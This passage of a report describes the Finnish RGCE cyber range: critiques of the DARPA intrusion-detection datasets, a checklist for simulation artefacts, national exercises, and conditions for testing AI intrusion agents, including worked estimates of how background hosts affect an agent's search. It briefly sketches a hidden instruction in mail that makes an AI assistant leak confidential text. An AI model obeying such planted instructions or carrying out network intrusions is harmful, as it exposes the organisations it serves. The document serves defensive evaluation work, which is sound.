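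McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a critique mostly of the 1998 round, found no published evidence that the simulated background was realistic enough for a detector to raise about as many false alarms on it as on real traffic. This mattered because the laboratory scored detectors partly on their false alarms, all of which come from the background. McHugh also thought the traffic volume was low. On four days he checked, it averaged between about 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second.

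McHugh did not settle whether these faults had changed the results, but he argued that the experimenters had to show that the faults had not, for instance with a pilot study. Three years later, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) examined the question using a detector so crude that it should have failed.

Their detector reads one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in each packet that asks to open a connection. During training it records which values occur, and during the test it raises an alarm for any new value, with at most one alarm a minute. The best version used the third of the four numbers in the sender's address. It detected 79 of 177 attacks, or 45 per cent, with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks. The four best systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected between 40 and 55 per cent.

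A new sender's address is poor evidence of an attack on a public web server, because new customers arrive all the time. In the simulation, Mahoney and Chan counted only 29 outside addresses in two weeks of attack-free traffic, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1 per cent of it. In real traffic they recorded at a university department's server, they counted 24,924 addresses, and more than half first appeared in the second half of the recordings. When they mixed this real traffic into the simulation, the detector that had found 79 attacks found none.

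The time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one, was another clue. Operating systems start it at a few standard values. In the simulation, many attack packets had a value one lower than the background traffic, even when both had the same source address. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory produced the attacks and the background on different machines. A version of their detector that used only this counter detected 24 attacks with 4 false alarms on the simulated traffic, but 5 attacks with 43 false alarms on the mixture.

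Mahoney and Chan then tried five serious anomaly detectors. On simulated traffic, one called LERAD found 87 attacks, of which they considered 49 plausible, meaning that LERAD had reacted to something that was part of the attack. On the mixed traffic it found only 30, but 25 of them were plausible. The plausible share rose for all five detectors.

The comparison has limits. The real traffic came from one server, was up to three years newer and contained some attacks of its own. Mahoney and Chan admit that their rules for what counts as plausible are somewhat subjective. A different server would have given different counts, but none of this seems likely to explain the difference between 29 addresses and nearly 25,000.

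Their counts also cast doubt on the RGCE result for browser names. The real web requests in their recordings carried 807 different browser names, 44 per cent of which appeared only once. Kokkonen's check flags any browser name unlike those in the training traffic. If the bots used only a few names, the check would easily catch an attacker's tool with an unusual name in the range, but on a real site it might flag hundreds of harmless visitors. The result for punctuation is more likely to hold on a real site, because an attacker who injects a database command usually needs the unusual symbols.

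### A checklist for artefacts

An artefact here is a pattern that comes from how the simulation was built and would not occur in real use. The table lists checks, based on the published criticisms, that a range's builder can make before a test. Most of the findings come from McHugh and from Mahoney and Chan. The timing finding comes from Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), who used their own network analysis tool to examine the 1999 data in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*.

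| Check | How to do it | What critics found in the DARPA data |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Count the different addresses, browser names and software versions, and see whether the counts keep growing | 5 browser names, against 807 in real traffic; 1 version of a remote login program, against 32 (Mahoney and Chan) |
| Errors | Look for damaged packets, split packets and misspelled commands | No checksum errors in 12 million packets; about 0.02 per cent of real packets had one (Mahoney and Chan) |
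| Separate machines | Compare attack and background packets in fields that the attack has no reason to change | Seven unrelated attacks had time-to-live values that never occurred in training (Mahoney and Chan) |
| A crude detector | Train a one-byte detector on attack-free traffic and see whether it finds attacks | It did about as well as the leading systems (Mahoney and Chan) |
| Volume | Divide the traffic by the number of supposed users | Far less per workstation than at a university (McHugh) |
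| Timing | Plot the traffic by hour and by day | Extreme variation over time (Brown and colleagues) |
| Targets | List the machines and services under attack, and check that ordinary users visit them and that other machines are attacked too | Three machines received 85 of the attacks (McHugh) |
| False alarms | Run one detector on the generated traffic and on real traffic from a similar site | No published comparison (McHugh) |

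A failed check matters only if a person or program in the test could use the pattern it found. For example, an unnatural time-to-live value is harmless when nobody inspects packets, but it could let a defender or detection program pick out an AI agent for the wrong reason.

The check on separate machines is particularly important in RGCE because the traffic nodes, as Kokkonen and colleagues describe them, run on Linux and use a single program. Linux normally starts the time-to-live counter at 64, and Windows starts it at 128. If a bot imitates a browser on a Windows laptop and its packets cross nine routers on the way to the furniture company, they arrive with a value of 55, where real Windows packets would arrive with 119. If all the customers' packets arrive with values below 64 and the attacker works from a Windows machine, a filter on this value alone will separate the attacker from the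 customers. JYVSECTEC may have dealt with this since 2015, but a buyer should ask whether it has.

Mahoney and Chan's own remedy was to mix real traffic into the simulated traffic. This suits detectors that analyze recorded traffic, provided that the owner of the real traffic agrees to its use and the detector can't tell the two sources apart. In a live test, it has the same weaknesses as replay, because recorded customers can't respond when a defender blocks them or the server fails. A more effective approach for live tests is to run some of the simulated users on Windows machines with ordinary browsers and launch the attack from the same kinds of machine as the background traffic.

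## Running a national exercise in the range

Four times a year, people from Finnish authorities, municipalities and companies spend a working week at Jamk's premises, where they join the simulated users in RGCE and defend modelled systems in a KYHA exercise. One exercise is for municipalities and operators of critical infrastructure, one for state administration, one for security authorities and one for healthcare, according to Jamk's *Ministers from different sectors visited the national cyber exercise in Jyväskylä* (2026). In recent years they have taken place in February, May, September and November respectively.

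JYVSECTEC builds the environment and runs the exercise week. One objective of the cooperation document between the Ministry of Transport and Communications and Jamk is to promote the annual exercises. A government-level cyber coordination group also takes part in the security authorities' exercise, according to the ministry's *Praiseworthy performance by security authorities in national cyber exercise* (2024).

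More than 80 organisations and 3,200 people had benefited from KYHA by November 2025, according to Jamk's *Resilience of Healthcare was tested in a National Cyber Exercise* (2025). That is about 250 people a year since 2013, although a single exercise now attracts more than 100. Either the early exercises were fewer or smaller, or Jamk counts returning participants only once. The table lists eight exercises, with a dash where details are missing from the organisers' accounts.

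| Date | Audience | Participants | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | First national exercise | — | — |
| 25–29 September 2023 | Security authorities | Over 200 people from nearly 20 organisations | A state attacks several authorities by different routes |
| September 2024 | Security authorities | — | Complex attacks combined with attempts to sway public opinion |
| 12–16 May 2025 | State administration | Over 120 officials | Incidents that may need government decisions; crisis communication |
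| 3–7 November 2025 | Healthcare | Three regional health and social care authorities, service providers and Kela, the social insurance institution | Attacks on patient information, pharmacy and home care systems |
| 9–13 February 2026 | Municipalities and critical infrastructure | Municipal bodies, logistics operators, traffic management and weather services | Attacks on land and sea transport and ports |
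| 25–29 May 2026 | State administration | — | Supply chains and critical dependencies |
| 21–25 September 2026 | Security authorities | — | Artificial intelligence "targeted" for the first time |

The September 2023 exercise was at most the largest technical and operational exercise in Finnish history. Jamk's *National cyber exercise tests the skills of security authorities* (2023) calls it the largest in history, but Cyber Shield 2020, the US National Guard exercise, had more than 800 participants.

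### Choosing the sector and the aims

The organisers start by choosing a sector and deciding what its people should practise. For February 2026 they chose logistics. They invited critical logistics operators, as well as municipal bodies from Kymenlaakso, a region on the south-eastern coast, according to Jamk's *National cyber security exercise strengthened the competence of municipal and logistics operators* (2026). One aim was to improve how organisations along a supply chain work together during an incident.

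The organisers must make such an aim more specific before anyone can build for it. Suppose the furniture company takes part with its delivery firm and the port where its sofas arrive. The organisers might decide that the three should discover within a day that they have the same intruder. The builder then knows that the intruder must leave traces in all three networks and that the teams need a way to contact each other.

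For this first step, someone from the port has to explain which failures would stop the ships and whom the staff would call, because a range operator can't work that out from a network diagram.

### Modelling the participants' systems

Jamk says that RGCE models several dozen organisation environments and that JYVSECTEC modifies the range as needs come up during planning. For the September 2023 exercise, JYVSECTEC modelled the technology of each participating organisation and digital services that society depends on.

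Equipping the range with the products that each of nearly 20 organisations already uses takes a lot of work, but it saves the defenders time. If the port's staff are used to one company's firewall and find another's in the range, they may spend a day learning a product that they can't use at the port.

This step almost entirely concerns the background and the systems under attack, but it still needs the participants' cooperation. An accurate copy of the port's network would also help a real attacker, so the port has to decide how much to tell JYVSECTEC. It might name the products it uses and describe how they connect, but withhold its real firewall rules. The copy would then look familiar to the staff, but an attack that works in the range might fail at the port, or vice versa.

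### Writing the scenario

In the September 2023 scenario, a state tried to influence the police, the Defence Forces, the Border Guard and other authorities through several routes. Rauli Paananen, Finland's National Cyber Security Director, told Jamk that participants could overcome the situation only by combining their information.

A scenario writer can create this situation by dividing the evidence between teams. Suppose the port's log shows a login at night from an unfamiliar address, which could be an employee on holiday. The delivery firm finds a program that contacts the same address every ten minutes, which could be an update service. Neither team has a strong reason to act until they compare addresses and see that they match.

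The background makes the puzzle harder. The port's log has 3,000 logins from 400 addresses, so its team will probably need the delivery firm's clue to find the right one.

RGCE also lets organisers include attempts to sway the public in a scenario, according to Marko Vatanen, a chief specialist at Jamk. In the Ministry of Transport and Communications release, he says attackers increasingly combine technical attacks with efforts to influence opinion and make an attack's effects seem larger. In the example, the red team could post on the range's social media site that the port has lost its customers' payment details. The site is part of the background, but one person has to write a believable post and another has to decide how the port should answer.

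Tero Kokkonen, one of the designers of RGCE's traffic generator and now director of Jamk's Institute of Information Technology, says the organisers update the exercise every year and always use the latest real attack techniques. According to Jamk, the May 2026 scenario used real attackers' methods to disrupt services for citizens. These updates keep the training current, but they make it hard to tell whether defenders have improved from one year to the next, because a better result may come from an easier scenario.

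### The exercise week

The participants form the blue teams. JYVSECTEC is responsible for carrying out the exercise, so its staff probably make up most of the red and white teams, though Jamk does not publish the line-up. For the furniture company, the delivery firm and the port, an exercise week might look like this:

1. On Monday, the blue teams log in, find out which machines they have and learn what normal traffic looks like.
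2. On Tuesday, the red team enters the delivery firm's network with a stolen password. At 10:40 it uses the firm's account to enter the port's booking system and changes the bookings.
3. On Wednesday, simulated lorries arrive for containers that the booking system doesn't list. At 15:10 the port's team reports an intruder.
4. On Thursday, the three teams compare their evidence. The false post appears, and a member of the white team telephones the port as a journalist.
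5. On Friday, the teams remove the intruder, restore the bookings and review the week.

The background matters most on the first three days. Without normal traffic on Monday, the defenders have nothing to compare Tuesday's traffic with. Thursday depends mostly on people, because simulated visitors can keep a website busy but can't discuss evidence or judge whether the port's answer would calm a worried customer.

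The real exercises include a lot of this human work. Valtori, which provides IT services to most central government agencies, takes part in the state administration exercise every year. Its chief security officer told Jamk that during the May 2025 exercise Valtori met regularly with other authorities to share information and consider what to do. Participants also followed crisis communication guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre had published earlier that year. Staff at the National Land Survey use the exercise to practise technical investigation, communication and cooperation between units.

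The organisers can also steer events. Paananen says they can direct a situation to the point where no single authority is responsible and the decision may pass to the government. If the port's team removed the intruder on Tuesday afternoon, for example, the other teams would have little to practise for the rest of the week, so the white team might let the red team back in through another account.

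Helping participants who get stuck is sensible in training, but if the white team helped an AI intrusion agent during a test, the agent's success would no longer show what it can do alone. A tester could reuse the modelled organisations, traffic and recordings from an exercise, but would have to decide in advance when staff may intervene.

### Observation and the review afterwards

After the exercise, the white team can compare the red team's log with the blue teams' reports. In the example, the red team entered the booking system at 10:40 on Tuesday and the port's team reported it at 15:10 on Wednesday, so detection took 28 and a half hours. The range's recordings might show that an analyst opened the relevant alarm on Tuesday afternoon and then closed it. To find out why, someone has to ask the analyst, who may have mistaken the login for a colleague's.

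If the alarm never appeared, the port needs a better detection rule. If it appeared and the analyst misread it, the port may need a list of the delivery firm's normal addresses. The review should also check for faults in the range, because a broken mail server could delay a report by hours even if the port's procedures were sound.

Participants say they take useful findings back to their organisations. Matti Ahola, chief information officer of Kymenlaakso's health and social care authority, told Jamk that the November 2025 exercise had given the authority many areas to develop. Fintraffic, the company that manages Finland's road traffic, has taken part for several years, and its head of production systems says the exercises have helped it develop its operating methods and training. Neither lists the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements were. The omission is understandable,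 because a list of weaknesses would interest attackers.

### Exercises outside KYHA

JYVSECTEC also runs exercises in RGCE outside the national KYHA series, which is a joint effort with the ministry. In December 2025, one such exercise trained more than 120 people from water services over three days, according to Jamk's *Cyber defence of water services strengthened in an exercise in Jyväskylä* (2025). Jamk organised it with the National Emergency Supply Agency, whose programme funded it.

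The organisers followed a similar procedure, presenting the situation as a threat to people's water supply and aiming attacks at different parts of the process. Participants had to solve the problems and recover from them, and they practised notifying the authorities.

An exercise's sector does not show which series it belongs to. Logistics operators had their own exercises with the supply agency before the February 2026 KYHA, and Jamk says that experience helped JYVSECTEC organise the national exercise. Systems modelled for a sector exercise can therefore become part of a national one. Anyone citing a participant count or a result should check who organised the exercise, since the totals of 80 organisations and 3,200 people are for KYHA only.

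In another exercise in 2025, authorities practised cooperating with each other. JYVSECTEC ran it, and Polamk, Finland's police college, supplied subject expertise and the police's point of view. Polamk's project manager called it the first of its kind, according to Jamk (2025).

### What happened to artificial intelligence in September 2026

Jamk's short notice on the September 2026 exercise has a headline about artificial intelligence, but the text below it gives only the dates, place and audience. It does not name any AI systems or describe what happened to them.

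AI systems were probably among the systems attacked. Jamk used the same verb in June 2023, when it said a state administration exercise "targeted" online services familiar to citizens, and the disruptions in that scenario did hit such services. But "targeted" can also mean that organisers chose something as a theme, and the May 2026 headline about supply chains and critical dependencies fits either meaning.

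The notice contains no evidence about whether the attackers used AI. They could have both used AI and targeted it, for example by having a language model write messages that trick another language model.

Suppose an authority has an AI assistant that summarises incoming mail. A human attacker could send it a message with a hidden instruction to include confidential text in its reply. The assistant would then be a victim, and the exercise would test whether the blue team noticed the leak. The attacker could instead use a language model to write a convincing message to an employee. AI would then be a tool, but a person would still choose the target and carry out the intrusion. Neither case would provide experience with an AI intrusion agent that finds its own way through the network.

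Anyone planning a test in the range should therefore ask JYVSECTEC which AI systems it modelled, whether they are still in the range, and whether the red team used AI to choose or carry out its actions. A modelled assistant with access to mail and files could be useful in a later test even if no AI attacked it in September, because an intrusion agent might try to get information through it.

### What studies have measured about learning

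According to Karjalainen, many builders have designed cyber ranges around technical functions and paid less attention to what people should learn from them. Karjalainen's 2021 dissertation therefore includes the two student surveys described in the section on building the range. Karjalainen, Puuska and Kokkonen reported the on-site survey in 2020, and Karjalainen, Kokkonen and Taari later surveyed students on an online exercise.

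In both surveys, the students' ratings of their own knowledge rose on most of the 44 topics. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because 44 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce only about two significant differences if nobody's ratings had really changed.

A more plausible alternative is that students who enjoyed the exercise may have rated themselves higher on everything afterwards. The online survey's one exception, packet analysis, is some evidence against this. Most teams had not used a suitable tool for it, so the students apparently distinguished between what they had practised and what they had not.

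The on-site result is also weaker because about three quarters of the people invited did not complete the questionnaire, and those who felt they had learned little may have been less willing to answer. Every student answered the online survey, so it does not have this problem.

Even so, a student may feel more confident about reading logs without finding attacks any faster. A better test would be to give each student one log with a hidden attack before the exercise and another afterwards, and record how long each search takes. Half the students should get the two logs in the opposite order, in case one is easier. Comparing these students with a similar group that spent the week in ordinary classes would show how much of the improvement came from the exercise.

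It is also unclear how far the findings apply to KYHA. The surveys covered students, while KYHA trains staff who may have investigated incidents for years and have less to gain from an introduction to the subject. The dissertation does include a study of in-service training for people already in work, but it is qualitative, so it can explain what they value but not show how much they improve. Kokkonen co-wrote both surveys and was one of the dissertation's supervisors, so this evidence comes from people close to RGCE. That isn't a reason to reject it, but an independent repetition would be valuable.

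The surveys also cannot separate the effect of the range from the effects of the teaching and teamwork. Karjalainen bases the design of exercises partly on collaborative learning, in which people learn by solving a problem together. A student who was taught to read logs by a teammate might have learned just as much on a network with no background traffic.

### How far the organisers' claims go

Jamk reports that participants rated the overall success of the 2021–2024 exercises at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were evidently satisfied, but Jamk does not say how many people answered, and the average could mean that seven in ten gave a 4 and the rest a 3, or that nine in ten gave a 4 and the rest a 1. The score also covers the whole week, including the organisation, the scenario and the meetings with other authorities, so it can't show that the background was realistic.

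Kokkonen drew a stronger conclusion from the September 2024 exercise, saying it indicated an excellent standard of expertise among the security authorities, who had effectively identified and countered its complex threats. The Ministry of Transport and Communications added that the authorities' competence had kept pace with threats that grow every year. Neither gave detection times or the number of attacks that succeeded. Kokkonen's institute also wrote the threats and could adjust their difficulty. To support the claim about keeping pace, the organisers would need to repeat at least one attack from an earlier year with defenders who had not seen it, and compare the detection times.

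Paananen told Jamk that participants had reported that the exercise helped them defend against cyberattacks. This is the claim that matters most for real security. The reports come from people who have faced real attackers, so they are more relevant than a satisfaction score. But an organisation that trains regularly may also have more staff and better equipment, which could explain its success. Paananen does not say how many participants reported a benefit or whether any found that the exercise had prepared them for the wrong thing.

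KYHA could make defenders much better even if RGCE does not predict how a real attack would unfold, because people can learn a useful procedure from an unrealistic example, as they do in a fire drill. To test whether RGCE does predict this, JYVSECTEC could choose a real intrusion whose investigators recorded when each alarm appeared and what the attacker did next. It could model the victim's network, repeat the intrusion against several teams who do not know the case, and check whether they miss the same signs as the victim and take about as long to catch the attacker. If they need less than an hour and the victim needed three weeks, the range probably lacks something that made the real intrusion hard to see.

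## Who can use RGCE and on what terms

An organisation can use RGCE through an invitation to a KYHA exercise or through a programme that the National Emergency Supply Agency funds for its industry. It can also commission an exercise or test, join a research project, or order a copy of the range. Individuals can get access by studying at Jamk. A commission or a research project would best suit someone testing AI intrusion agents, because they need to choose the attack path and repeat it many times.

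### Invitations and industry programmes

Participation in a KYHA exercise is by invitation from the organisers. According to Jamk, they also hold closed events during the exercise week, where other organisations from the sector and public decision-makers can learn how to take part. Jamk does not say in its accounts of the exercises whether participants pay. Staff from an invited organisation get a week of training, but all the teams share one scenario, so no participant could rerun an attack twenty times to test an agent.

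The supply agency's project for logistics, water supply and finance ran from August 2022 to June 2026. The agency's Digital Security 2030 programme and Jamk paid for it. Jamk's project page, *Huoltovarmuuskriittisten toimijoiden kyberturvallisuusharjoitustoiminnan kehittäminen*, says companies and authorities can also practise stopping an incident from spreading between industries, because the range holds several industries on one platform.

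The National Emergency Supply Agency reports that more than 300 people took part in the project's three pilot exercises and 217 answered the feedback surveys. Respondents gave the exercises 3.8 out of 4 for developing their organisation's competence, and all of them wanted their organisation to take part in similar exercises again. This is good evidence of demand, but respondents were not given a price when asked. The agency says the project makes continuous training possible but does not explain who will pay for it now that the project has ended.

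A successor project for manufacturing runs from 2026 to 2028, again with money from the agency and Jamk. According to Jamk's *Valmistavan teollisuuden resilienssi*, the project maps the companies' supply chains and systems, identifies the main threats, writes a joint specification, builds the environment and holds a pilot exercise. The environment will centre on the systems that control production, according to a 2026 notice from the agency (Huoltovarmuuskeskus in Finnish), *Valmistavan teollisuuden kyberuhkiin varautumiseen vahvistusta uudella harjoitusympäristöllä*. Neither page gives a date for the pilot exercise, so a tester who wants to attack a modelled factory may have to wait until 2028.

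### Commissioned exercises and tests

JYVSECTEC also tailors exercises to single organisations, according to Lötjönen's *Vastuullisuus kyberharjoitustoiminnassa* (2026). Jamk's *CyberSec4Europe, Flagship 1 Cyber Security Exercise, 1/2021* mentions one in which the retail cooperative Keskimaa and the mobile operator Telia practised preventing cyberattacks. RGCE should need less building work for a customer whose industry it already models.

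The staff can also tailor the content. For the 2025 exercise with Finland's police college, they created more than ten cybercrime cases, with traces that eventually led investigators to other types of crime, according to Jamk's news item about the exercise.

Testing an AI intrusion agent differs from training staff because the customer brings the attacker. Public documents suggest that JYVSECTEC could provide such a test. According to its entry in ECSO's list of providers, RGCE offers tailored environments for research and development as well as for training. Research.fi lists the range as a research service in which users may run real attacks, and Jamk names security testing among its experts' skills. But none of these documents describes a test with an outside attacker, so a tester would have to negotiate the terms.

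They also do not set out who is eligible. A foreign tester can at least cite the cooperation document that Jamk and the Ministry of Transport and Communications signed in November 2024. It covers artificial intelligence as well as cyber security, and the partners intend to promote the use of RGCE outside Finland, according to Jamk (2024).

### Joint research projects

Partners in a joint project usually share the cost and help decide what Jamk builds. Jamk's *A cyberattack targeted at food production value chain can have serious consequences* (2021) describes a project that added food production to RGCE. Its partners included the food companies Atria, Fazer and Valio, two large retail groups, telecoms companies, farms and two authorities. The plan was to model the industry's technology and working processes, then try out attacks and malware on them in a pilot exercise. Jamk has a similar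 project with energy companies, including Fingrid, which runs Finland's main electricity grid. Each research project has a parallel investment project.

Some projects are open to people with no technical background. Flagship 1, the 2021 exercise in the European research project CyberSec4Europe, was one of these and had 36 participants from 22 organisations. Jamk had planned to hold it in Jyväskylä but moved it online because of the pandemic. People can therefore use RGCE remotely, though Jamk does not describe how it connected participants to an isolated range.

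An AI project might also find a partner at Jamk. In b2match's *A possible project partner?* (2025), a notice on a site for finding research partners, a Jamk specialist offers RGCE and the university's secure computing cluster for training and testing machine learning models. One of the three European Union funding calls listed in the notice is about AI agents for real-world applications. The notice does not mention intrusion agents, but it shows that Jamk is willing to combine the range with AI research.

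### The copy in Canada

In November 2022 Jamk announced an agreement to supply Fanshawe College, in London, Ontario, with a replica of RGCE. Jamk's *Award-winning CyberRange soon in Canada* (2022) says that Jamk would also share its knowledge with the college's specialists and teachers, and the college would join a network called CyberRange Hub. According to Fanshawe College, JYVSECTEC was to build the replica on the London campus and tailor it to the college's needs.

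Jamk has probably delivered the copy of RGCE. A later, undated announcement by Fanshawe College, which seems to be from 2024, describes a new cyber range in its School of Information Technology and names JYVSECTEC as the partner. The announcement does not call the range a copy of RGCE, but it's hard to see what else it could be. There is less evidence that the college uses the range regularly, because the announcement explains what it is for but gives no number of courses, students or exercises.

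An associate dean at Fanshawe told the student newspaper, Interrobang, that the Finnish partners have built models of health care, the food chain and transport, and that Fanshawe can build and contribute others (*Fanshawe enters partnership to improve cybersecurity education*). If the sites exchange models, a tester could run the same attack path in Jyväskylä and in Ontario to see whether the result depends on one site's staff and hardware. Neither institution has explained how the exchange works or whether outsiders can book the Canadian range.

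### Prices and public money

Jamk lists no price for using RGCE on its pages about exercises, projects and teaching, and neither side gives the replica's cost in its account of the Canadian agreement. Finnish public bodies publish their larger purchases in Hilma, the national register of procurement notices. A buyer could check there what an authority has paid for an exercise, although small purchases and cooperation agreements may not appear.

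The only prices on Jamk's cyber security page are tuition fees for students from outside the European Union and the European Economic Area. For courses that start in August 2027, the bachelor's degree in information and communication technology costs EUR 10,000 and the master's degree in cyber security EUR 12,000. Jamk's open university also teaches individual cyber security courses. The page does not list which courses use RGCE, though the students in Karjalainen's surveys trained there. A student might also get access by writing a thesis for JYVSECTEC, which commissioned Vatanen's thesis.

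In May 2025, Jamk reported nearly EUR 25 million of development work, which works out at about EUR 1.8 million a year. Jamk does not separate spending on technology from spending on expertise. The total is a poor guide to the cost of a new range, because someone copying RGCE would not have to repeat all the research behind it but would still need hardware, software licences and staff.

The food project gives a better idea of what it costs to add an industry. It and its parallel investment project had a combined budget of EUR 1.4 million from the European Regional Development Fund, Jamk and the partners. That sum also paid for work on how companies share information about threats, so the technical model alone presumably cost less. The public pages on the supply agency's two projects don't list budgets.

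### What an AI evaluator must settle before booking

The table shows how far RGCE's public documents answer an evaluator's practical questions.

| Condition | What to settle | Public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Can the range run the model, or exchange text with one outside? | Partly. Jamk has a secure computing cluster (b2match), but no document describes a link to an outside model |
| Repeated runs | How many weeks are free, and how many copies of the environment can run at once? | No |
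| Resets | How long does it take to restore every machine the agent could have changed? | No |
| Logging | Which traffic, commands and alarms can the evaluator take away? | Partly. Users can capture traffic at several network layers (Research.fi), but no document says who keeps the recordings |
| Confidentiality | Who may see the model, its attacks and the modelled organisations? | Partly. Jamk lists the rules it works with (Lötjönen) but no terms for outside testers |
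| Right to publish | Can the evaluator report failures and describe the range? | No |

ECSO's checklist for buyers covers internet access for individual machines, parallel copies, saved states and replay of events. ECSO advises buyers to have providers fill it in, but the published document contains no answers for RGCE. An evaluator could add the questions about publication and confidentiality and send the checklist to JYVSECTEC.

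Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run it on their own machines. Staff could bring such a model into the range on a disk. A model with 400 billion weights stored at one byte each takes up 400 gigabytes. That would fill the memory of five 80-gigabyte graphics processors, and the agent would need more memory to read files. b2match's *North European Cyber Days 2026* does not give the size of Jamk's cluster or say whether it connects to the range. It does describe a group of nearly 50 people whose AI work focuses on applying open-source products, so Jamk's staff probably know how to run such models.

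Developers of many leading models do not release the weights, so testing one of these models in the range requires a controlled link to the developer's servers. A gateway could pass text between those servers and one machine in the range, and block everything else. Even if the link is safe, the evaluator has to tell JYVSECTEC what would pass through it. For example, if the agent opens a modelled hospital's network plan, the text of that plan goes to the developer.

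NATO's Crossed Swords exercise may offer a precedent. Kovacs (2026) reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak programme into the exercise in 2026. An evaluator could ask the organisers how they connected the models.

Suppose the evaluator wants 30 runs on a silent network and 30 on a populated one, with up to eight hours for each run and an hour to reset the machines. One copy of the environment would need up to 540 hours, or just over three weeks of continuous use. Four copies would finish in less than six days, if the hardware can run them without slowing down. The national exercises take four weeks a year, plus preparation, so the evaluator should agree on dates early.

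A reset has to cover the background as well as the target. During a run the agent may change a password, leave a program on a laptop or email a simulated employee, and any of these could help or hinder the next run. Staff can return a virtual machine to a saved state in minutes. RGCE also contains physical devices, according to its entry in ECSO's list, and somebody may have to restore those separately. The evaluator can check the reset process by running the same scripted attack after several resets and comparing the logs.

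Lötjönen's slides name Katakri, the Finnish authorities' tool for auditing information security, and the national and European Union rules for classified information, but don't specify what level of classified material RGCE may hold. An evaluator with an unreleased model would need to know who can log in to the machine that runs it. JYVSECTEC may have to ask companies whose systems it modelled before it lets an outsider's agent explore them.

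Jamk's researchers have published experiments from RGCE, including Kokkonen's tests of attack detectors, so the university doesn't forbid publication in general. But an evaluator would want to publish the kind of details Jamk has so far kept private, such as how many hosts the agent could reach and what the defenders could do. Before the first run, the evaluator should get written permission to publish them. The contract should also say who tells the manufacturer if the agent finds an unknown vulnerability in a commercial product, and how long everyone must wait before describing it publicly.

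## Does background make it harder for an AI agent to find its way?

Extra hosts, accounts and documents give an AI intrusion agent more to search, but they may also give it more ways in. Which effect is larger depends on what the agent is looking for, how it searches and what the builder has left on the extra machines. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have tested agents on networks with very different amounts of background but have rarely changed the background while keeping everything else the same.

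### What a fuller network costs the agent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window, or working memory, holds a limited number of tokens, and testers usually also cap the total it can use in a run.

Suppose the agent scans the furniture company's network and the scanning tool prints 150 tokens about each host. Ten hosts produce 1,500 tokens, and a thousand produce 150,000. Before each new command, the program running the model normally resends everything in the agent's working memory. If the long scan result stays there for the next 200 commands, the model processes 30 million tokens of scan output. If all of these tokens count against a limit of 100 million, one scan uses 30% of it. A more careful agent saves the result to a file and searches the file for database servers, as a human tester would.

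When the working memory fills up, the program can have the model summarise the earlier text and continue from the summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) mentions this technique, context compaction, in its account of long runs on a British test range. The summary may omit a detail that seemed unimportant, such as a username in an old invoice. An agent that reads more irrelevant text fills its memory more often, so it has more chances to lose a detail it needs.

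False leads can also waste an agent's time. If a server called "customer-archive" contains only test data from five years ago, the agent may spend an hour breaking into it before finding that out, and may then waste more effort trying to use the data.

### Ten hosts and a thousand

Suppose the agent may take 300 actions, and the attack path runs through three hosts: the web server, a database server and a backup server with a full copy of the customer records. Breaking into each of them takes 20 actions, which leaves 240 for checking whether hosts matter. Each check takes 10 actions, including reading any files the host shares with the whole network, so the agent can check 24 hosts.

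An agent that searches blindly picks hosts at random, without repeats, until it has found all three. With 10 hosts, it always succeeds, because it can check them all in 100 actions. With 1,000 hosts, the chance that all three are among the 24 it checks is (24 × 23 × 22) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998), or about 1 in 82,000. It would need roughly 8,000 actions for an even chance.

Now suppose the agent follows clues. It knows the web server's address, because customers use it. A settings file there contains the name of the database server, and a nightly job on the database server copies data to the backup server. The agent checks three hosts and finishes in 90 actions, whether the network has 10 hosts or 1,000.

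Clues are rarely so clear. Suppose the files on the web server mention ten hosts that might come next, only one of them useful, and the files on the database server do the same. The agent then checks 12 hosts on average and 21 at worst, still within its limit of 24. If each set of files mentions 50 plausible hosts, the agent needs 52 checks on average and finishes within the limit only about one time in ten.

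A large number of hosts makes a blind search impractical, but only the number of plausible names in the files affects an agent that follows clues. That agent would find a network of 60 hosts with 50 convincing names in each set of files harder to search than a network of 1,000 hosts with one convincing name in each set. Actual agents probably fall between the two, following clues while they have them and scanning widely when they run out. A builder who wants to slow them down should therefore put more work into the documents than into adding machines.

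### When extra hosts help the agent

The example so far assumes that the other 997 hosts contain nothing useful. Suppose instead that one host in 500 has a shared file containing a working password for the customer records. The chance that at least one of the extra hosts has such a file is 1.4 per cent on the small network, which has 7 of them, and 86 per cent on the large one, which has 997. The agent still has to find the password, but even the blind agent, with its 24 checks, now succeeds about 1 time in 20, up from 1 in 82,000.

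Traces of earlier attacks can also help an agent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. An agent might gain the same advantage at a company that never fully cleaned up after an intrusion, or in a range that staff had not fully reset between runs.

Whether extra hosts help or hinder an agent depends partly on its goal. Every extra host is another chance of success if the agent is looking for any serious weakness, but if it needs one particular set of records, most extra hosts are a distraction unless they hold a password or a connection that leads there. If a tester reports only that the agent "succeeded on a network of 1,000 hosts", without stating its goal, readers can't tell whether the network's size was an obstacle.

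### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built The Last Ones, one of the best-documented ranges for AI attackers. It simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 hosts in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for them.

The agent begins with access to the network and a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from host to host and take apart a program to see how it works. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones and that each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

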